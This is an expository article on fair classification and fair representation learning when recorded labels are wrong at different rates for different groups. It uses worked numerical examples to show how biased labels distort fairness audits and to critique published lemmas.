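# Learning fair representations from labels whose errors depend on the group

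## Labels that are wrong more often for one group than another

Label bias occurs when the answers recorded in a machine-learning system's training data are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one social group than for another. In supervised learning, a program called a classifier receives many past cases, each pairing a person's features (age, test results, work history) with a label (ill or healthy, hired or turned down), and learns to predict the label from the features. Researchers in fair machine learning have built many methods to even out the results of such predictions across groups. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) point out in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that many of those methods assume the labels are correct. When they are not, the classifier learns the errors too, and a check of its predictions against the same records counts each copied error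 as a success.

The problem is especially troublesome for fair representation learning, which re-encodes people's features to remove information about their group before any classifier uses them. These methods often need labels to decide which information to keep, and biased labels can reintroduce information about the group.

### Arrests, heart attacks and job applications

Criminal courts and parole boards increasingly use statistical tools to judge how likely a person is to offend again. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) explains that these tools actually predict a new arrest, and the chance that an offence leads to an arrest varies. In *A Tale of Two Countries*, a report on the years 2010 to 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Black people in the United States were 3.64 times as likely as White people to be arrested for possessing marijuana,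 although the two groups used it at comparable rates. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) finds that differences in how many days people use the drug cannot explain the gap, but that the gap shrinks after accounting for the days on which people buy it in public, which Black respondents report doing more often. Arrest records therefore partly reflect how visible the conduct was.

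*Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* found widespread racial disparities in arrests for drunkenness and driving under the influence, as well as for marijuana. After marijuana was legalised, arrests fell for both Black and White people, but the relative disparity between them grew.

In medicine the recorded label is usually a diagnosis. Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, studied 1,126 consecutive patients with a suspected heart attack or a related condition at a hospital in Edinburgh. Doctors there used a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, with a single threshold of 50 nanograms per litre. The researchers ran a more sensitive test on the same patients and set thresholds of 34 for men and 16 for women, because the upper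 limit of the normal range is about twice as high in men. By the new standard, 111 women and 131 men had a type 1 heart attack, the kind counted here. The old test had identified 55 of these women and 117 of these men, so the old label missed 50% of the affected women and 11% of the affected men. It produced no false positives in either sex, as expected when both new thresholds are below the old one.

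These rates are only as accurate as the new standard, which has some independent support. Of the women whom only the new test identified, 25% died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 24% of those whom the old test had identified and 4% of those with no heart attack on either test. But the rates depend considerably on the choice of threshold. With a single cut-off of 26 for both sexes, the sensitive test identified 80 women and 142 men, and the old test identified 31% fewer women and 18% fewer men. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports a later trial with 48,282 patients, which found the same imbalance. Separate thresholds raised the number of patients with detected heart injury by 42% among women and 6% among men. Women's outcomes after a year did not clearly improve, and women with heart injury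 were still less likely than men to receive treatment.

Hiring data record employers' decisions, which experiments have tested for racial bias. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The résumés with White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with these names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, compared with about 15 for applicants with African American-sounding names. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) puts the difference in callback rates at 3.1 percentage points in this experiment and 2.6 points in a later one with new college graduates.

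Random assignment makes gaps in callback rates informative. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned each résumé's name, major, minor and grade average, so the groups were equally qualified on average and a fair employer would have called them back at equal rates. If anything, such experiments understate the gap, because some employers will not notice what a name is meant to signal.

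### Observed and ideal labels

In every case, x is a person's features and a is their group. The group is either A, the privileged group, which the errors favour or spare, or B, the protected group, which they disadvantage. The observed label ỹ is the one in the data. The ideal label y is the one a fair and accurate process would have produced, and it is not in the data. Both labels are either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). A positive label can help or harm the person depending on the case, so a missed positive hurts a heart patient but benefits an offender.

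The "ideal" label y has two meanings in this literature. Sometimes it is a fact that nobody recorded, such as whether an artery was blocked. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, call this the "true" label and give the underdiagnosis of heart disease in women as an example. In other work, y is the decision that should have been made. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) treats the observed label as a biased and noisy stand-in for an unobserved fair one, and illustrates this with a loan application. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Representation Learning with Unreliable Labels*, define ideal labels as the results of fair decisions that sensitive information did not influence.

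Doctors can check each patient's diagnosis with a better blood test, but no test shows whether a particular job applicant should have got an interview. Résumé experiments can show only an average effect of names on callbacks, and researchers disagree about what makes a decision right for an individual applicant.

Records can also mislead when they contain no mistakes. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) discusses a US programme that referred patients for extra care based on their predicted health costs. The cost predictions were good for every group, but at the same risk score Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients, because unequal access to care had kept spending on them down. The cost records were therefore accurate but mismeasured need. Mhasawade and colleagues use "label bias" to mean that the relation between the recorded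 quantity and the wanted one differs between groups.

### Four models of how labels go wrong

To reason about errors that nobody can see, one has to assume something about how they arise. The simplest model is uniform noise, which Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, also call symmetric. Every label flips with the same probability η, whoever the person is. This kind of noise does surprisingly little harm. If a classifier's real error rate is R, it will disagree with the noisy labels at the rate

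η + (1 − 2η)R.

With η = 0.2, a classifier that errs on 10% of people disagrees with 26% of the labels, and one that errs on 20% disagrees with 32%. The more accurate classifier still disagrees with fewer labels as long as η is below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason a learner can simply minimise its errors on the noisy data, provided it has enough of them.

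Under class-conditional noise, the two kinds of error can have different rates. The flip rate ε⁺ is the share of ideal positives that carry a negative label, and ε⁻ is the share of ideal negatives that carry a positive one. Within each class, the rate is the same for everyone.

Group-dependent label noise, the model that Wang, Liu and Levy study, gives each group its own pair of flip rates:

ε⁺(a) = P(ỹ = 0 | y = 1, a) and ε⁻(a) = P(ỹ = 1 | y = 0, a).

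When label error rates differ between groups, ranking classifiers by measured error may no longer give the same order as ranking them by true error. Suppose that labels in A are clean and that those in B flip at a uniform rate of 0.3. By the formula above, a real mistake about a member of B adds only 0.4 times as much to the measured error as one about a member of A. A learner that minimises measured error will therefore favour A whenever improving accuracy on one group reduces it on the other.

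Prejudice may also distort the labels of both groups at once. In *De-biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), some ideal positives in the protected group become negatives and some ideal negatives in the privileged group become positives. In the notation used here, ε⁺(B) and ε⁻(A) are both above zero.

Each group's flip rates form a transition matrix, with the row (1 − ε⁺, ε⁺) for ideal positives and the row (ε⁻, 1 − ε⁻) for ideal negatives. This relies on the assumption that ỹ is independent of x given y and a, which means that once the ideal label and the group are fixed, nothing else about a person changes the chance of an error.

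Most methods need a further condition, ε⁺ + ε⁻ < 1 in every group. Let p be the share of ideal positives in a group and q the share of recorded positives. Then

q = p(1 − ε⁺) + (1 − p)ε⁻, and so p = (q − ε⁻) / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻).

If the flip rates add up to exactly 1, the denominator is zero. An ideal positive and an ideal negative then have the same chance of a positive record, so the labels carry no information about y within the group. If the rates add up to more than 1, a positive record is evidence of an ideal negative. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi require only that each matrix be invertible, which for two classes excludes a sum of exactly 1. The stricter condition, that the rates add up to less than 1, also ensures that a positive record is evidence of an ideal positive.

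The same equation shows how much a résumé experiment can establish. Random names make p equal in the two groups, so the gap in callbacks is

p[ε⁺(B) − ε⁺(A)] + (1 − p)[ε⁻(A) − ε⁻(B)].

A gap of 3.1 points proves that the flip rates differ, but we cannot tell from it whether employers overlooked good Black applicants or called back weak White ones. The two errors require different corrections.

Under instance-dependent label noise, the chance of an error also varies with x, so it can differ between two people in the same group with the same ideal label. This is often more realistic. The old troponin test missed affected women with concentrations between 17 and 49 and caught those at 50 and above. If x includes the concentration, "half of all affected women" is an average over patients whose diagnosis was almost certain to fail and patients whose diagnosis was almost certain to succeed. Marijuana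 arrests probably behave similarly, because the risk of arrest depends so much on where people buy. Instance-dependent noise is much harder to estimate because one table per group is no longer enough, and Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi note that methods for this setting have no theoretical guarantees in general. What follows therefore assumes group-dependent noise by default, as a workable approximation.

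### An example with 2,000 people

Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and that 500 people in each group are ideal positives. All of A's labels are correct. In B, 40% of the ideal positives carry a negative label, and no ideal negative carries a positive one. So ε⁺(B) = 0.4 and the other three flip rates are zero. B's records then look like this, with the transition matrix in brackets:

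| Group B | Recorded positive | Recorded negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal positive | 300 (0.6) | 200 (0.4) | 500 |
| Ideal negative | 0 (0) | 500 (1) | 500 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Someone who has only the data sees the bottom row, with 300 positives in B and 500 in A. They can't tell from those totals whether B has fewer qualified people or 200 wrong labels. Someone who also knew the flip rates could calculate B's true share of qualified people as 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

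The contamination rates come from the table's columns. In B, a share α = 0 of the recorded positives are really negative, and a share β = 200/700, or about 29%, of the recorded negatives are really positive. Flip rates describe how the recording process treats a given kind of person, but contamination rates also depend on how common ideal positives are, so they change from one population to the next even if the process stays the same.

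### Measures of fairness and of information

Write ŷ for a classifier's prediction. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction:

|P(ŷ = 1 | a = A) − P(ŷ = 1 | a = B)|.

Equalised odds uses labels. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes it as requiring equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier predicts to be positive, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it predicts to be positive. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates.

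Group sufficiency applies to classifiers that output scores, such as a 30% risk of illness, and holds if a given score implies the same chance of a positive label in every group. Mhasawade and colleagues favour it because a single cut-off then means the same level of risk for everyone. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi point out that a score cannot satisfy sufficiency together with either demographic parity or equalised odds if ideal positives are more common in one group. In the example, both groups have the same share of ideal positives, so a perfect classifier would satisfy all three criteria, and any gap comes from the labels.

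A classifier that reproduces the recorded labels exactly makes no errors in either group when measured against those labels, but it has a demographic parity gap of 20 points (50% in A, 30% in B). Measured against the ideal labels, its true positive rate is 100% in A and 60% in B, so it fails equal opportunity and therefore equalised odds, even though its false positive rate is zero in both groups. It also fails sufficiency, because the ideal label is positive for none of its negative predictions in A but for 29% of them in B.

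Mutual information expresses how strongly two variables are connected. It is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(u; v) = H(u) − H(u | v),

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits. (A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.) Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent. In the example I(y; a) = 0, because the ideal label is equally common in both groups, while I(ỹ; a) is about 0.03 bits. That is a small number, but all of it comes from the 200 wrong labels.

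### Fair representations, and how the labels undo them

A representation is a set of numbers z that a program, the encoder, computes from a person's features. All later work uses z instead of the features. A fair representation should carry as much information as possible about the task and none about the group a. If z is independent of a, any classifier can be used, because every prediction based on z alone is also independent of a and has a demographic parity gap of zero.

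Zhang and colleagues (2023) trace the development of fair representation learning. Zemel and colleagues (2013) assigned each person probabilistically to clusters, though information about the group could still leak through. Louizos and colleagues (2015) instead used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses x into z and a decoder network is trained to rebuild x from z, while a penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a simple reference distribution.

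Removing information about the group from a representation can also remove information that helps predict the label. If work history predicts job performance and also differs between men and women, an encoder that deletes every trace of sex will delete much of the work history. Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain that when group and label are correlated, the representation can be random or degenerate with respect to the label. Louizos and colleagues therefore used labels in training so that z would keep what helps to predict them, but the only labels available are the recorded ones.

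In the running example, suppose that x reveals both a person's ideal label y and their group. The encoder could then output z = y, which contains everything the task needs and nothing about the group. But this z is not the best predictor of the recorded label ỹ. Of the 1,000 ideal positives, 800 have a positive record, so the best prediction from y alone is an 80% chance of a positive record for each of them. With the group as well, the prediction becomes 100% for A and 60% for B. As a result, I(z; ỹ) rises from 0.61 bits when z = y to 0.73 bits when z also contains the group. A training objective that rewards information about the recorded label therefore favors including the group, which adds 0.12 bits, while the fairness term penalizes it. The outcome depends on how heavily the designer weights the two terms.

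Even if the encoder is trained without the labels, a classifier on z must still be trained with them. The harm then depends on how well the encoder removed information about the group. If z contains nothing about the group, even among people with the same ideal label, then everyone's chance of a recorded positive is 0.8 times their chance of an ideal positive. A person with a 55% chance of being an ideal positive gets a prediction of 44% and falls below a cut-off of one half, whether they are in A or B. The wrong labels then reduce accuracy but leave parity intact. If z still contains information about the group, the classifier can use it to learn B's lower rate of recorded positives. Zhang and colleagues (2022) have this danger in mind when they deny that a debiased representation guarantees fair predictions. Their remedy is to make z predict y instead of ỹ, which requires inferring a label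 that no one has observed while the encoder is still learning.

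## What a fairness audit reports when its labels are biased

An auditor checking whether a classifier treats two groups alike usually runs it on people whose labels are already on file and compares its error rates between the groups. If some of those labels are wrong, the auditor is measuring how often the classifier disagrees with the records. Diochnos calls a classifier's error rate against correct labels its risk, and its error rate against possibly faulty labels its disagreement rate. Under uniform noise, the disagreement rate still ranks classifiers correctly. But a fairness audit compares groups, and if one group's records contain more mistakes, the groups' disagreement rates can differ even when their risks are equal.

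### How label errors change the measured rates

Take one group and a finished classifier. Its true positive rate and false positive rate refer to the ideal label:

TPR = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1) and FPR = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0).

The auditor can compute only the same rates for the recorded label. Call them t and u:

t = P(ŷ = 1 | ỹ = 1) and u = P(ŷ = 1 | ỹ = 0).

The people with a positive record are a mixture. A share 1 − α of them are ideal positives, who get a positive prediction at the rate TPR, and a share α are ideal negatives, who get one at the rate FPR. Among the people with a negative record, a share β are ideal positives. Therefore

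t = (1 − α)TPR + α·FPR
u = β·TPR + (1 − β)FPR.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) derive an equivalent pair of equations in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. They wanted to tell neutrons from gamma rays in a detector. Nobody can collect a pure sample of either, so they treated the training data as two contaminated samples.

The derivation assumes that, among people with the same true label y and group a, the classifier's prediction ŷ is independent of the recorded label ỹ. Under group-dependent noise, this holds for anyone who was not in the training data, because the prediction depends only on x and perhaps a.

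Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

t − u = (1 − α − β)(TPR − FPR).

The difference TPR − FPR shows how well the classifier separates ideal positives from ideal negatives, and it is zero for a coin toss. Label errors shrink it by the factor 1 − α − β. Blanchard and colleagues require α + β < 1, which they describe as saying, in a certain sense, that most labels are correct on average. Bayes' rule links this to the flip rates. With p the share of ideal positives and q the share of recorded ones,

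α = (1 − p)ε⁻ / q and β = pε⁺ / (1 − q),

and a little algebra then gives

1 − α − β = p(1 − p)(1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻) / [q(1 − q)].

So α + β < 1 is the same condition as ε⁺ + ε⁻ < 1, as long as the group contains both kinds of people.

Someone who knows the contamination rates can run the calculation backwards. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the inverse, which in the present notation is

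TPR = t + α(t − u) / (1 − α − β)
FPR = u − β(t − u) / (1 − α − β).

If the classifier is better than chance, t is greater than u, so the true TPR is at least as high as the measured one and the true FPR is at least as low. These errors can therefore make a useful classifier look worse than it is, but never better. They also affect the two rates separately. Missed positives (ε⁺ above zero) don't change the measured TPR, because everyone still recorded as positive is truly positive. They raise the measured FPR, because the people who were missed are counted among the recorded negatives.

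### A fair classifier that fails its audit

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, A's labels are all correct and 200 of B's 500 ideal positives are labeled negative. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups.

In B it gives a positive prediction to 400 of the 500 ideal positives and to 100 of the 500 ideal negatives. The 200 mislabelled people are ideal positives, so 80% of them, or 160, get a positive prediction. The auditor therefore counts 260 false positives among the 700 recorded negatives, an FPR of 0.37, although 160 of those 260 predictions are right.

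| Measure | A | B, ideal labels | B, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Share with a positive prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is affected most here, since only 240 of B's 500 positive predictions match the records. On these figures the classifier passes equal opportunity but fails equalised odds by 17 points, and it seems to give B far too many positive predictions. The obvious fix, a stricter cut-off for B, would take positive predictions away from people who should have them. Something similar could happen with the Edinburgh heart patients. If a tool correctly flagged the women whom the old troponin test had missed, an audit against the old diagnoses would count each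 of them as a false alarm.

Suppose prejudice also helps the privileged group, so that 40% of A's ideal negatives carry a positive label, while B's records stay as they are. Now α(A) = 200/700, and the measured TPR in A drops to 0.63 while its FPR stays at 0.20. In B, the measured TPR is 0.80 and the FPR is 0.37. The classifier therefore appears to favour B among both recorded positives and recorded negatives, even though it treats the groups identically and the recorded labels favour A.

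Summary measures of accuracy have the same problem. A common one is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Menon and colleagues show that

measured AUC = (1 − α − β)·AUC + (α + β)/2,

so label errors pull it towards one half, the value for random guessing. If a model has an AUC of 0.90 in both groups of the example, the auditor will find 0.90 in A and 0.79 in B.

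Menon and colleagues conclude from this formula that the model with the highest AUC on the faulty records also has the highest AUC on correct ones, because the measured AUC rises linearly with the true one. Finding that model doesn't require knowing α or β. The same holds for the balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates, and they prove that it is essentially the only error measure that keeps this property under arbitrary contamination. But these results apply only to choosing between models for one population. Each group has its own line with its own slope, so errors in the records alone may produce a gap in AUC between groups.

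### An unfair classifier that passes

Suppose instead that the auditor finds a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups. The classifier then satisfies equalised odds exactly on the recorded labels.

In A the labels are correct, so these are the true rates. In B, α = 0 and β = 2/7, and the inverse formula gives

FPR = 0.3 − (2/7)(0.5) / (5/7) = 0.10.

Counting people gives the same result. The classifier gives a positive prediction to 210 of B's 700 recorded negatives. These include 160 (80%) of the 200 ideal positives mislabelled as negative, so the other 50 come from the 500 ideal negatives. An ideal negative in A is therefore three times as likely to get a positive prediction as one in B. If the prediction decides who gets a loan, unqualified applicants from A are far more likely to get one than unqualified applicants from B, but the audit shows no difference.

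Accuracy is misleading in the other direction, because the records understate it for group B. Measured against the records, the classifier is correct for 75% of people in A and 73% in B. Measured against the ideal labels, it is correct for 75% in A and about 85% in B.

Developers can easily produce this kind of result by tuning a classifier until its false positive rate on past data reaches a chosen limit, as many do. Blanchard and colleagues point out that when the data are contaminated, the true rate will generally differ from that limit. The measured and true rates agree only if β = 0 or the classifier is no better than chance. In the example, a developer who sets the limit at 30% for each group, and whose classifier catches 80% of recorded positives in both, gets the unfair classifier just described.

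### What label errors do to demographic parity

The demographic parity gap is computed without labels, so a finished classifier's gap stays the same however many labels are wrong. The classifier that failed its audit gives a positive prediction to 50% of each group, so its gap is zero. The one that passed gives a positive prediction to 55% of A and 45% of B, a gap of 10 points. An auditor who also measured this gap would have seen the difference, but without the ideal labels could not have told whether a real difference between the groups justified it.

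However, the labels affect training, and so determine which classifier the auditor sees. Suppose that people's chances of being an ideal positive, given their features, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. A model that also uses group membership and fits the recorded labels as well as possible will predict that chance for members of A, but 0.6 times that chance for members of B, because 40% of B's ideal positives are recorded as negative. With a cut-off of one half, a member of A needs a 50% chance of being an ideal positive to be classified as positive, while a member of B needs 83%. Half of A meets the cut-off, but only a sixth of B does. The auditor would correctly measure this 33-point gap, which was produced by the labels and is larger than the 20-point gap in the labels themselves.

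### Scores and group sufficiency

An auditor may also check group sufficiency. Let r be the chance, given a person's features and group, that they are an ideal positive. Menon and colleagues use the relation

P(ỹ = 1 | x, a) = ε⁻ + (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)r,

with the flip rates of the person's group. A score equal to r satisfies sufficiency on the ideal labels, but in the example an auditor would find that a score of 50% goes with a positive record for 50% of people in A and 30% in B. A score that a developer fits to the records of each group separately passes the audit, and then a score of 30% means a 30% chance of being an ideal positive in A and a 50% chance in B. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi prove that enforcing sufficiency on biased labels necessarily has this effect. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that a common remedy for unequal calibration, adding the group as an input or fitting a model for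 each group, can directly introduce unfairness when the recorded label is biased.

Mhasawade and colleagues also ask when an audit on the recorded label can be trusted. If the recorded label doesn't depend on the group once the ideal label is known, a score that is sufficient for the ideal label is also sufficient for the recorded one, so a failed audit is evidence of real unfairness. A passed audit is weaker evidence of fairness, because the recorded label may be too noisy to reveal a difference. They leave the exact assumptions needed to trust a pass for later work. For two classes with group-dependent noise, the equation above is enough to find them. If both groups have the same flip rates, and these add up to less than 1, equal chances of a positive record imply equal chances of being an ideal positive. A sufficiency audit on such labels therefore gives the right answer, even if ideal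 positives are more common in one group.

### When predictions and label errors are connected

All the corrections so far fail if the classifier's predictions are related to the label errors. This happens most simply when an auditor reuses the training data. A flexible model can memorise the records, errors included, so that t = 1 and u = 0 in B. The inverse formula then gives an impossible FPR of −0.4, when the true FPR is zero. A negative rate is a sign that either the contamination rates are wrong or the predictions and the errors are related. But such a relationship can also produce wrong rates that look plausible, so it is better to audit on people who were not in the training data.

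The connection can also be built into the way the labels arise. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and somebody has to fill in a label for everyone it turned down. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this situation, in which the label is always correct when the decision is positive and can be wrong only when it is negative. Everyone who has both a positive decision and a positive label is then a real positive, and so

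t = TPR · P(y = 1) / P(ỹ = 1),

with all the quantities taken within a group. The measured equal-opportunity gap is the difference between two true positive rates, each multiplied by its own group's factor.

Suppose that in each group 500 people would repay a loan, and the bank lends to 400 of them. In group A the filled-in labels are right, and the auditor measures a TPR of 0.80. In group B the bank assumes that only 50 of the people it rejected would have repaid, when in fact 100 would have. B then has 450 recorded positives, and the measured TPR is 400/450, or 0.89. The bank looks better at recognising good borrowers in B because it underestimates how many of the people it rejected would have repaid. If it recorded every rejected applicant as a defaulter, its measured TPR would be 1 in both groups. Label errors of this kind can therefore make a useful classifier look better, whereas under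 group-dependent noise they could only make it look worse.

Instance-dependent noise can have the same effect. The old troponin test missed the women with lower concentrations, and a classifier that also relies on the concentration is probably more likely to miss these patients too. The women with a recorded heart attack are then the easier cases, so the classifier's measured TPR will be higher than its TPR for all affected women. Two contamination rates per group are not enough to correct this, but one can still bound the true rates, as Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) do in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*.

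### Lemma 1 and Theorem 3 of Wang, Liu and Levy

Wang and colleagues give a different formula for the true rates, and it is incorrect under their own noise model. Their Lemma 1 states that within each group

TPR = (1 − ε⁺)t + ε⁺u
FPR = ε⁻t + (1 − ε⁻)u.

Lemma 1 is described as an extension of the result by Menon and colleagues, which obtains the measured rates by mixing the true ones in proportions set by the contamination rates. Lemma 1 instead obtains the true rates by mixing the measured ones in proportions set by the flip rates.

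The proof begins correctly. It splits the ideal positives into those with a positive record and those with a negative one:

TPR = (1 − ε⁺)·P(ŷ = 1 | ỹ = 1, y = 1) + ε⁺·P(ŷ = 1 | ỹ = 0, y = 1).

It then drops y = 1 from both conditions, which turns the two probabilities into t and u. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that the classifier learned only from the noisy labels, so all its information about y comes from them. But a trained classifier makes predictions from a new person's features, which carry information about y whatever the person's record is.

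In group B of the example, the second probability concerns the 200 ideal positives with a negative record. The classifier gives a positive prediction to 80% of them. Lemma 1 uses u instead, which is the average over all 700 recorded negatives, or 37%. It therefore gives a TPR of

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.37 = 0.63,

when the true value is 0.80. For the FPR it gives 0.37 when the true value is 0.20.

The step requires ŷ to be independent of y given ỹ, while the noise model makes ŷ independent of ỹ given y. In B, both conditions can hold only if the classifier is useless. Under the noise model, ideal positives with a negative record get positive predictions at the TPR, and ideal negatives with a negative record get them at the FPR. The lemma's assumption makes these two rates equal.

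Lemma 1 does give the right answer for a model that has memorised its training records. With t = 1 and u = 0, it yields a TPR of 0.6 in B, which may be why the argument seems plausible. For new people, however, it gets the direction of the bias wrong. Subtracting its two equations gives TPR − FPR = (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)(t − u), which implies that label errors make a classifier look better at separating the classes than it is, whereas the correct relation implies that they make it look worse.

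Theorem 3 builds on the lemma. It says that if a classifier satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, the true gaps between the groups are

|TPR(A) − TPR(B)| = |t − u| · |ε⁺(A) − ε⁺(B)|
|FPR(A) − FPR(B)| = |t − u| · |ε⁻(A) − ε⁻(B)|.

The unfair classifier that passed its audit is a direct test, with t = 0.8 and u = 0.3 in both groups. Theorem 3 predicts a TPR gap of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and no FPR gap. In reality there is no TPR gap, and the FPR gap is 0.20. The theorem thus finds a gap of the right size in the wrong error rate, and even the size matches only because half of B are ideal positives. Under the noise model, the correct gaps are

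|TPR(A) − TPR(B)| = |t − u| · |k(A) − k(B)|, with k = α / (1 − α − β)
|FPR(A) − FPR(B)| = |t − u| · |m(A) − m(B)|, with m = β / (1 − α − β).

The general warning that Wang and colleagues draw from Theorem 3 still holds. A classifier that satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels also satisfies it on the ideal labels only if k and m each have the same value in both groups, or if the classifier is no better than chance. When label errors differ between groups, equal values across groups would usually be a coincidence. Wang and colleagues also remark that the hidden unfairness grows as the model gets better at predicting the noisy labels. This remains true for given contamination rates, because both gaps are proportional to t − u.

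Contrary to Theorem 2 in the same paper, equalised odds on the recorded labels does not guarantee equal true positive rates (TPRs) on the ideal ones, even if the flip rates are the same in every group. This is because k depends on how common ideal positives are as well as on the flip rates. Suppose that in both groups 40% of ideal negatives carry a positive label and every ideal positive is labelled correctly. Ideal positives make up 50% of A and 80% of B. If the auditor measures t = 0.7 and u = 0.2 in both groups, the true TPR is 0.90 in A and 0.75 in B. A sufficiency audit can be trusted when the groups have the same flip rates, but an equalised-odds audit also requires them to have the same share of ideal positives.

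The US National Science Foundation's public record of the paper by Wang and colleagues includes no correction. The mistake matters in practice because one of the paper's two training methods uses the formulas of Lemma 1 as its fairness constraint and the other uses formulas derived from them.

Their experiments still support the general warning, because the relevant comparison does not use the lemma. They took five prediction tasks, flipped training labels at different rates in different groups, and trained classifiers to satisfy equalised odds on the flipped labels. They measured the largest gap in TPR or FPR on test data whose labels they had not flipped. On Adult, a data set for predicting incomes, the gap was 0.47% after training on the original labels and 8.36% after training on the flipped ones. For predictions of rearrest with four groups defined by race and sex, it rose from 5.89%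 to 12.93%. The gap was larger with flipped labels in all six comparisons, although for rearrest with two groups it rose only from 2.27% to 2.98%.

Even fairly small error rates widened the gap. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of women's labels in Adult and left men's alone, it rose from 0.47% to 3.91%. These tests treat the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for rearrest, so they measure the effect of the added errors, not how unfair the classifiers were to begin with.

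## The view that a fairness constraint can undo the bias

A fairness constraint is a condition that a classifier must meet during training, such as a demographic parity gap of zero. Researchers have usually assumed that it reduces accuracy, because a learner restricted to fair classifiers can never fit its data better than an unrestricted one. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, reply that the usual tests measure this loss of accuracy against biased labels. If positives are equally common in two groups under unbiased labels, a classifier that accepts one group more often than the other must make errors in at least one of them. Closing the gap can therefore make the classifier more accurate, but doesn't guarantee it, because a classifier that tosses a coin for everyone also satisfies the constraint.

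### Tests with both kinds of label

To check this, Wick and colleagues needed ideal labels, so they simulated them. In one set of experiments they simulated people, made the ideal label independent of the group, and then added an adjustable amount of bias to the labels. In another they used COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants in a Florida county. They treated its record of who reoffended within two years as ideal and added bias to it. Reoffending rates in COMPAS differ between groups, so they also made a version with some people dropped to even out the rates.

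They compared an ordinary classifier with three fair ones. The first fair method penalises a demographic parity gap on the training data, and the second, reweighing, changes how much each training example counts. The third, their own, applies the penalty to people who have no labels. The penalty added to the training loss is the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, so computing it requires no labels.

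The fair classifiers sometimes did worse than the ordinary one when scored on the biased labels, but they did better when scored on the ideal labels, and their lead grew as Wick and colleagues added more bias. In the version of COMPAS with unequal rates, fairness reduced accuracy when there was little added bias and improved it only once the added bias was large enough.

They also made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data, a form of selection bias. The two methods that relied on the training data then overcorrected and favoured the protected group, while the one that used unlabelled people stayed close to parity. *How to be fair?* (2024) instead finds that reweighing corrects selection bias but not label bias.

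Simulations like these show what happens if the groups' ideal labels are alike, and Wick and colleagues leave practitioners to judge whether they are. A little evidence also comes from real data. *ABCFair* (2024) trained several fairness methods on the biased labels of a school data set that also has unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the biased labels but more accurate when tested against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

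### When equal opportunity recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a much stronger result for a simple model. Let h* be the classifier that makes the fewest errors against the ideal labels, given the features. They assume that h* accepts the same share of each group and misclassifies a share δ of each. Its errors are spread evenly, so everyone it accepts has a probability 1 − δ of being an ideal positive, and everyone it rejects has a probability δ. Ideal positives are therefore equally common in the two groups. Group A's labels are correct, but a share ε⁺(B) of group B's ideal positives are labelled negative. The learner has unlimited data and may use a different rule for each group.

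The running example fits this model. Here h* is the classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, so δ = 0.2. Only 240 of the 500 people it accepts in B have a positive label, so most of these acceptances are recorded as errors. A learner that minimises recorded errors will reject everyone in B, because that gives 300 errors, compared with 320 for h*.

Now require equal opportunity on the recorded labels. The classifier h* meets this condition, because missed positives leave the measured TPR unchanged. Rejecting all of B gives a TPR of zero there, so the learner would have to reject all of A as well, and A's correct labels make that expensive:

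| Rule for both groups | Errors in A | Recorded errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h* | 200 | 320 | 520 |
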